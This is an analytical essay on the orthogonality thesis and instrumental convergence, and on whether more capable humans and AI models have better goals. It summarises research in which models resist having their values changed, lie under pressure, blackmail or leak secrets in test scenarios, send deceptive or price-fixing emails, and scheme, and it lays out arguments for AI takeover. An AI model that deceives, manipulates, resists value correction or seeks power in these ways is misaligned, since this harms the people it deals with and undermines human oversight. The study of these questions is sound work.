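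Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the AlphaGo+++ example. The program could consider every thought on the list without believing them all. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the program will correctly reject the claim that keeping promises is better when keeping them makes no difference to the game. Häggström sees that this reading of "better" is open to challenge, so he offers a second example, in which "killing everyone is bad" means that killing everyone would reduce the amount of pleasure in the world. The program could then believe the claim without caring about the loss of pleasure.

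One reader of Müller and Cannon's paper illustrated this with a thought experiment. Suppose you knew that the people around you were unconscious characters in a simulation, and that all real humans, including your children, would be tortured forever unless white won a certain game of Go. You would happily bribe the black player to lose. You would understand a lecture about honorable play, but it would not change your mind.

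*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) puts the distinction most clearly. A superintelligent machine might give the best answers to moral questions, and write excellent papers on ethics, without wanting to act on any of them. People do seem to revise their final goals, but Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this suggestion because they refuse food for the sake of another goal. Dung also has a safer reply, which is that humans and AI systems are very different, so reasoning might change our goals but not theirs.

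In an online discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon answered readers who drew the same distinction. They interpreted the orthogonality thesis to mean that a machine cannot even consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. That is a misreading, since Bostrom's thesis concerns the goals a machine can have and not the ideas it can consider. Müller and Cannon still held that any intelligence general enough to threaten humanity would be too general for the thesis to be true of it. But they granted that they had no theory of goals, and that an agent might need some immovable goal to judge anything at all, which is close to Häggström's point. They also stressed that they did not deny the risk and wanted a sound argument for it.

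One of their demands seems fair. They said that people whose arguments rely on instrumental intelligence should explain how it would work in the machines companies are building, not just in the theory of rational choice.

### Would a machine protect its goal?

Häggström's reply depends on the machine judging a change of goal by its current goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires this. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has.

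A critic in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a forum discussion of that paper, answers with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and her choice prevents it.

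The disagreement is about how a machine measures success over time. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 paperclips a day for 100 days. If it keeps that goal, it makes 100,000 paperclips. If its goal changes to making cakes after the first day, it makes only 1,000. A machine that counts paperclips over the whole period will protect its goal, but one that judges each day by the goal it has that day loses nothing by switching, and would do best to switch to a goal it can't fail to achieve. Another participant in the discussion noted this odd consequence and said that nobody had found a satisfactory formal description of an agent that is indifferent to whether its goal changes.

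Southan and his colleagues are therefore right that rationality alone doesn't settle the matter, but the critic is right about any machine that evaluates future outcomes by its present goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires and found that instrumental rationality biases them toward preserving those desires. This bias doesn't guarantee that they will do so, but it supports Häggström's position.

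Häggström admits that his reasoning also fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but doesn't claim to refute it. He also concedes that his defense of stable goals is slightly circular, because it assumes that intelligent agents can have such goals.

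Many philosophers accept some of these claims. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% toward internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment brings some motivation with it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also think that other motives can override moral motivation.

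Even the strongest form of internalism would not protect us, as Dung points out. Internalists know that some people can discuss ethics brilliantly without being moved by it, and conclude that such people are not making sincere moral judgments. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could say that it had not meant what it said, but everyone would still be dead.

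### Three meanings in one book

James Fodor had made a similar charge against Bostrom three years before Müller and Cannon. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), he finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The first is the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans can do. The second is a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, rather like IQ. The third is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Fodor rates how likely four steps of Bostrom's argument are under each meaning:

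| Step | Human tasks | Single quantity | Means-ends skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI quickly improves itself far beyond us | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains all the superpowers, such as hacking and manipulation | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It never changes its goal | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

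No column makes all four steps likely, so Fodor concludes that Bostrom can complete his argument only by switching columns. But several of the entries aren't justified.

Fodor reasons that intelligence could speed up its own growth if it is a single quantity, but that a collection of separate skills has no single quantity to multiply. But a single quantity might still grow slowly. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings happen within two years, but if each takes twice as long, only three happen in seven years. Separate skills can also help improve each other, and a commenter on Fodor's essay pointed out that an AI could improve several at once. The entry for rapid self-improvement should therefore be "unclear" in all three columns.

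The superpowers row is the most important. A machine that can do whatever people can do will be able to hack and persuade, but Bostrom's superpowers require doing so better than the rest of civilization combined. The machine won't necessarily be that good, so "highly likely" is too strong. In the second column, "highly unlikely" makes sense if the quantity resembles an IQ score, since a program can score well and be good at nothing else. It does not make sense if the quantity measures effectiveness at every mental task.

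Fodor thinks that means-ends skill isn't enough for scientific research, fluent language or social manipulation. That would be true of a chess program, but general skill at prediction includes predicting people, and a planner that can predict how people will react to each thing it might say already has much of what it needs to manipulate them. A good planner that lacks a skill can also plan how to acquire it. So Fodor's "highly unlikely" is wrong for a planner that can plan across many domains.

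On absurd goals, Fodor notes that human mental tasks include pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own desires. He finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a machine could do these things well and still care only about paperclips. Dung criticizes this step from understanding to motivation, and "unclear" would be a fairer entry in the first column. The second column is rightly "unclear" already, because we can't infer a system's goals from how effective it is. "Likely" in the third column is too strong, because skill at choosing means is as compatible with sensible goals as with absurd ones.

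The entries in the last row depend on how the machine works. "Unlikely" is reasonable for a machine that thinks as humans do, but not for every machine that matches human abilities. "Unclear" is fine for the single quantity. For means-ends skill, Gallow's result gives some support to "likely", as long as the machine judges the future by its present goal.

With these corrections, Bostrom no longer has to switch columns, since no step is unlikely for a broad means-ends reasoner. But most of the entries are now "unclear", so Fodor has shown that much of the argument still needs evidence, though not that it is inconsistent.

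### Getting rid of the word

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong had already proposed a way to avoid such disputes. He thinks "intelligence" has too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the usual word only because it is well established. For his purposes, it matters whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, not what goes on inside it.

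The claim that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds ridiculous when reworded to say that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would do the same task. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis with a thought experiment about an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of any action. An ordinary AI with some goal, such as making paperclips, could use the oracle to predict the result of each action it might take, then pick the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together, the two would form a superintelligent system with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would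 stop working when connected to an AI with certain goals.

This is also a good answer to Müller and Cannon. The oracle can move between as many frames as they like. It can even answer questions about what a wise person would think of the plan, and the ordinary AI can ignore the answers.

Armstrong defends a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals too complicated for the agent to keep track of. That such agents can exist doesn't mean that they will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people make this mistaken inference, partly because "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated" to anyone who knows statistics. In a small poll reported there, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or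 no relationship. In another version of the poll, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. Nearly all developers want AI that gets along with people, so a strong link between high intelligence and decent goals could exist in practice even though it isn't logically necessary.

### The argument with one meaning

We can now rebuild the argument using only skill at steering:

1. AI development will produce systems that are far better than people at steering events, in many areas and not just one.
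2. If such a system has a goal that conflicts with human survival, people will be unable to stop it.
3. Skill at steering does not determine what a system steers toward.
4. At least one such system will have a goal that conflicts with human survival.
5. Therefore AI will wipe out humanity.

The conclusion follows from the first, second and fourth premises without any change of meaning. If those premises are uncertain, so is the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first a probability of 80%, the second 50% if the first is true, and the fourth 25% if both are true. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. Häggström's own estimate for the next hundred years is also around 10%. The orthogonality thesis, now the third premise, isn't part of the calculation. It answers the objection that the fourth premise must be false because a superintelligent machine would be good.

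The third premise is now almost true by definition, since we can measure skill at steering toward any goal. It could still fail in practice if a system needed certain goals to learn to steer well. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues along these lines that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. On its account, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence can't be separated from its values.

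That may describe animals well, but developers can choose what to reward. Dung notes that they can train a system to excel at maximizing nearly any reward, including a meaningless one. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles forever instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce skill at complex real-world tasks. This question deserves more attention than the definition of "intelligence", because if only some rewards can produce that skill, very capable machines might be limited in the goals they can have.

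The second premise is true by definition if "better at steering" means getting your way even when everyone tries to stop you, but the first premise then becomes much harder to establish. If it means doing more with the same resources, the first premise is easier to establish but the second needs evidence, because a machine could make better plans than any general and still lose to people who control the power stations. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, which splits "intelligence" into capability and power for a similar reason. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep most of the control even when AI is very capable. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne avoid the word "intelligence" by discussing what happens if AI systems become "extremely powerful", which is clearer but leaves open how the systems would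 get that power.

The first premise is an empirical claim about what companies will build. It concerns breadth of ability, so AlphaGo's superhuman play at Go is no evidence for it. An AI system's success at long tasks in unfamiliar surroundings is some evidence, and success against people who are trying to interfere would be stronger evidence.

The fourth premise is also empirical. It is usually supported by instrumental convergence, the claim that power and self-preservation are useful for nearly any goal, so capable systems will tend to seek them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats this as a claim about instrumentally rational agents, with the orthogonality thesis as a separate premise, and reports that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general formal argument for it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the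 leading defenses establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. If that is right, the argument is weak because nobody has shown that machines with ordinary goals would try to take control, not because the word "intelligence" is ambiguous.

IQ evidence has very little bearing on the rebuilt argument. The first premise is not supported by a machine's high score or by the human g factor. The modest link between IQ and success among humans cannot establish or refute the second premise.

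## What can the morals of intelligent people tell us about artificial minds?

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, more capable machines might tend to have better or worse goals than less capable ones. There are no superintelligent machines to study, so people on both sides of the debate look at intelligent humans. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) summarize the hopeful argument, which they call dubious, that intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, so more capable AI systems should naturally tend toward ethical behavior. But studies of people nearly always measure intelligence by test performance, while the danger from a machine depends on how well it can steer events toward its goals.

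### Two lists of scientists

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a hopeful view in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy might care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and goals are rarely so unrelated unless something has separated them. The orthogonality thesis is named after the word for "at right angles", and Aaronson says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in which the two are still somewhat related.

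His main evidence is education. It has made people better at getting what they want, but he thinks it has also improved what they want by widening their sympathies, and that it helped end slavery. He also treats the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He says most Nazi professors were second-rate and resented their better colleagues, while the Allies had Bohr, Fermi and Turing, partly because the more moral side attracted the smarter people.

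A critic in the LessWrong discussion *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* replies that knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and that most people already have some moral goals. A doctor who learns about germs washes her hands because she already wanted her patients to live, but a poisoner could use the same knowledge to harm people. This reply explains medical progress better than it explains the end of slavery, which required many people to start caring about strangers they had ignored. But they may have been extending the sympathy they already felt for their neighbors, and a machine might not have any.

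World War II is a single case and hard to interpret. The winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. Several of the scientists Aaronson names had fled the Nazis because they were Jewish, so their choice of side is weak evidence of how intelligence affects morals.

Armstrong also begins with scientists, but his range from the humane to the monstrous. Darwin was a humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun was amoral. Oppenheimer was on the left and von Neumann on the right. The worst are the Nazis Philipp Lenard and Oswald Teichmüller, the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. Armstrong takes this as a hint that high intelligence doesn't strongly affect ethics.

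Armstrong's list of scientists is equally consistent with a modest link between intelligence and morals. Suppose that the two correlate at 0.2, and that these scientists were three standard deviations above average in intelligence. Their expected morals would be 0.6 standard deviations above average, but individuals vary so much that about 27% of such people would still have worse morals than the average person. Armstrong's examples do refute the claim that intelligence guarantees decency, which is all he needs to show for his thesis.

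Neither man's examples illustrate the ability to steer events toward a goal. Armstrong defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals, but he chose these people for their science. Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society, but his bombs did nothing to achieve that.

### What three studies of people measured

Psychologists have much better evidence than lists of names. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) combined 23 samples with 27,011 people and found a correlation of −0.19 between ability and prejudice. If we pick two people at random, the one with the higher ability score is less prejudiced about 56% of the time. The link was stronger for ethnocentrism, a general hostility to other ethnic groups (−0.28), than for prejudice against particular groups (−0.16). Right-wing attitudes had a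 similar correlation with ability (−0.20), but whether those attitudes are a moral failing is a political question.

Participants in all 23 samples took ability tests. The tests measured general intelligence or a combination of several abilities in seven samples, fluid ability in eight, and acquired knowledge in four. In the other four, they measured short-term memory, mental speed, or reading and writing.

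*Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* used two British data sets with 15,874 people and found that lower g in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood, largely through socially conservative views. Because the intelligence tests were taken decades before the attitudes were measured, prejudice probably doesn't cause the low scores. The finding still doesn't show whether the less prejudiced adults were better at getting things done.

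In 2019 the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos studied behavior instead of attitudes. They gave people a matrix test, sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, and had them play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each player in this game does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Over time, the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more.

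That may show foresight rather than kindness. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. After each round there is a 75% chance of another, so a pair plays four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 12 points each. A player who defects from the start against someone who never forgives it can expect only 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. A completely selfish player who thinks ahead will therefore cooperate, and so would a paperclip maximizer if it could use the points to make more paperclips.

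A third study, by Lawrence Bobo and Frederick Licari in 1989, used Wordsum, the ten-word vocabulary test. They analyzed Americans' survey answers about whether people such as communists and atheists should be free to speak in public. Onraet and colleagues list a correlation of −0.22 between ability and prejudice for the study's 1,473 people. The study is one of their 23 samples, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

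None of these studies measured people's ability to steer outcomes separately from their morals. The surveys didn't test whether tolerant people could run a town or rescue a failing restaurant. The closest measure was the money that players earned in the prisoner's dilemma, but they earned it by cooperating.

### Almost any correlation is possible

Suppose that test scores correlate at 0.2 with a moral measure, such as freedom from prejudice, and at 0.43 with skill at steering, the average from studies of simulated towns and factories. It is tempting to conclude that people who are good at steering must be slightly more moral too. But these two figures are compatible with almost any relationship between steering and morals. If a and b are the two correlations with test scores, the third correlation can be anything in the range

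ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here is

0.43 × 0.2 ± √((1 − 0.43²)(1 − 0.2²)) ≈ 0.086 ± 0.885

or anywhere from about −0.80 to 0.97.

We can see why by drawing each measure as an arrow, so that the correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Correlations of 0.2 and 0.43 are angles of 78.5° and 64.5°. The arrows for steering and morals can then be anywhere from 14° apart (a correlation of 0.97), if they lie on the same side of the arrow for test scores, to 143° apart (−0.80), if they lie on opposite sides. Aaronson may be right that the angle between test scores and morals is pretty large but less than 90°, though for AI risk we need the angle between steering and morals.

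Two imaginary countries illustrate the extremes. In the first, ruthlessness accounts for all the variation in steering that test scores don't explain, and its absence accounts for all the remaining variation in morals. The correlation between steering and morals is therefore −0.80, and the people who get their way mostly treat others badly. In the second country, patience takes the place of ruthlessness. It helps people both carry out long plans and treat others well, so the correlation is 0.97. Psychologists who gave only intelligence tests would find the same correlations, 0.2 and 0.43, in both countries.

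Real life is surely less extreme, because many separate things affect both steering and morals, and so does chance. We can write the correlation as

0.086 + 0.885p

where p is the correlation between the part of steering and the part of morals that test scores don't explain. If the shared part of the test scores were the only link, p would be zero and the correlation would be about 0.09. The better steerer would then be the more moral person in about 53% of pairs. But a p of just −0.1 would cancel even that. If p could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.35.

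The best way to narrow the range is to measure steering and morals in the same people. Researchers could have 1,000 people manage a simulated town and record whether they return a lost wallet. That would give the correlation between the two to within about 0.06. Researchers could also measure traits that might affect both, such as patience and ruthlessness, to estimate p better.

Better intelligence tests would help less. Danner and colleagues' estimate of 0.86, for what two intelligence tests and two simulations had in common, is about the highest reported correlation between intelligence tests and steering. If test scores correlate with morals at 0.2, even that estimate allows a correlation between steering and morals anywhere from −0.33 to 0.67. The tests would have to correlate with steering at more than 0.98 to guarantee a positive one.

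This weakens fearful arguments as much as hopeful ones. Brilliant Nazis are no better evidence about the morals of good steerers than tolerant professors are. It also doesn't show that steering and morals are unrelated. Human data have other problems too. A good education could produce both high scores and tolerant attitudes, and nearly all humans share motives, such as love for their children, that a machine might lack.

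### Learning morals from human text

The inference from intelligent people to artificial minds may partly hold for language models, because they learn from what people have written. In Onraet and colleagues' data, prejudice correlated at −0.26 with acquired knowledge but only −0.15 with fluid ability. Perhaps people with large vocabularies are less prejudiced because they better understand ideas such as fairness, consent and stereotyping. If so, the human studies may have measured the kind of knowledge language models are best at acquiring, and a model trained on far more text than anyone could read should have more of it than even a well-read person.

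The numbers are suggestive at best. The difference between kinds of test missed the strict significance threshold that Onraet and colleagues set for multiple comparisons. Vocabulary also reflects schooling, which could reduce prejudice in other ways, such as by bringing together children from different backgrounds.

The bigger problem is the gap Dung pointed out between knowing moral concepts and acting on them. In people the two may go together because parents teach children what kindness is and also reward them for being kind. A model that learns to predict text has to predict a villain's lines as well as a hero's, which requires understanding both characters but not preferring either.

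Ren and colleagues tested how far knowledge and behavior go together in AI systems. They gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, then compared it with the models' scores on tests of ethics. Higher scores are better on all three:

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
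| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

Knowledge of ethics rose with capability at least as reliably as success on a set of graduate-level science questions, which had a correlation of 0.78 with capability. But more capable models also behaved worse, showing more sycophancy. Both correlations with capability are strong enough here to determine the sign of the correlation between knowledge of ethics and resistance to sycophancy, which must lie between −0.97 and −0.13. Across these models, then, those that knew more about ethics tended to be more sycophantic.

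These models are old, and their MACHIAVELLI scores differed little. Ren and colleagues also warn that other tests of behavior may not follow the same pattern. But their results still refute the idea that moral understanding automatically makes a model behave better.

Honesty shows a similar split. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and at −0.60 with honesty. Part of the negative correlation with honesty could arise because a model can lie only about questions on which it has a belief, and stronger models have beliefs about more of them. Suppose that a weak model has beliefs about 40% of the questions and contradicts half of them, while a strong one has beliefs about 90% and contradicts 40% of those. The strong model lies on 36%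 of the questions and the weak one on 20%, even though the strong one contradicts a smaller share of its beliefs.

The choice of models can reverse a correlation. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares scores on a test of common-sense reasoning and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Across eight fairly small models from one family, the correlation was −0.99. Among large models from several families, it was above 0.78. Repeating a misconception isn't lying, so the title is misleading. But if a correlation among small language models can have the opposite sign among large ones, a correlation among people is a poor guide to either.

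### Values and conduct in more capable models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured models' values directly by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes and inferring how much they valued each one. More capable models had more similar values, probably because they had learned from much the same text. They were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, with some exceptions. They were also less willing to have their values changed later, which is good only if those values are good. By one calculation, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, which hardly any of the people who wrote its training text would endorse.

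These findings assume that models have stable preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this with 100 series of related choices, checking whether a model's preferences always moved in the same direction along a series. For example, a model that would rather save ten people than a painting shouldn't choose the painting over twenty people. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 Mini was consistent in 74% of the series and the larger GPT-5.4 in 59%. Reasoning improved consistency at every size of GPT-5.4, but larger versions were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

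In cooperation games, AI models have done the opposite of what the human experiment would lead us to expect. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that reason step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, with models that don't, such as GPT-4o. In a typical version of the public goods game, one of the games it used, four players each have 100 points and can put them into a pot, which is doubled and split equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, but a player who keeps her points while the others contribute gets 250. The reasoning models cooperated less, and groups with more of them earned less over repeated rounds. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation even when players could enforce norms, while ordinary models cooperated about as well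 as people.

These were simple games with early reasoning models, so we shouldn't conclude that reasoning makes AI selfish in general. The selfishness wasn't clever either, because the groups of reasoning models lost money by it. But anyone who had used the results from people to predict how these models would behave would have been wrong.

Larger samples give less dramatic results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models' general and scientific knowledge and put the models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Across 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behavior. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40. Models with similar knowledge differed in safety depending on who had developed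 them, which suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

This study has the same mismatch as the human ones, because knowledge is different from the ability to steer outcomes. Across 20 of the models, knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at customer service tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Those two figures alone are consistent with any correlation between task success and good behavior from −0.98 to 0.48.

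*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to measuring steering. It used a simulation in which each AI agent runs a vending machine business for a year, much like the shirt factory simulation that psychologists use with people. The agents were told to make a profit and were given no instructions for or against deception. When several businesses competed, the agents sent each other 2,583 emails, and 12.6% of them contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. Across 12 models, a model's rate of such emails had almost no correlation (−0.07) with its profit rank when it ran a business alone.

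About two thirds of the bad emails contained false claims, and many of those may have been mistakes. The researchers had a record of the agent's reasoning for 218 bad emails, and only 33 of those showed clear intent. Circumstances predicted misconduct better than skill did. The odds of a bad email were 1.65 times as high when the other agent had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock.

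With only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. That range is still narrower than the −0.80 to 0.97 we get by combining studies of tens of thousands of people. We can therefore learn more from a small study that measures steering and conduct in the same systems than from a huge one that measures something else. Because the small study is of AI systems, we also don't have to assume that machines resemble people.

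Newer models show the same gap between ability and safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI can apply abstract human rights to people's lives. GPT-6.1 had the highest capability score of the 15 models, well ahead of the next best, but it scored only slightly higher on avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, a much less capable model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

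Capability can affect conduct even when the correlation between them is near zero. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that a conflict between goals had a stronger effect on the misbehavior of more capable models. Suppose a weak model misbehaves in 10% of cases whether or not its goals conflict, and a strong one in 2% of cases without a conflict and 18% with one. If half the test cases involve a conflict, both models misbehave 10% of the time overall, even though the strong one is safer when its goals don't conflict and more dangerous when they do.

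Reasoning can also change the kind of misconduct. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), the reasoning versions of two Chinese models schemed and deceived less than the standard versions, but openly did the wrong thing in about 80% of cases. An evaluator who looked only for deception would have concluded that reasoning had made the models safer.
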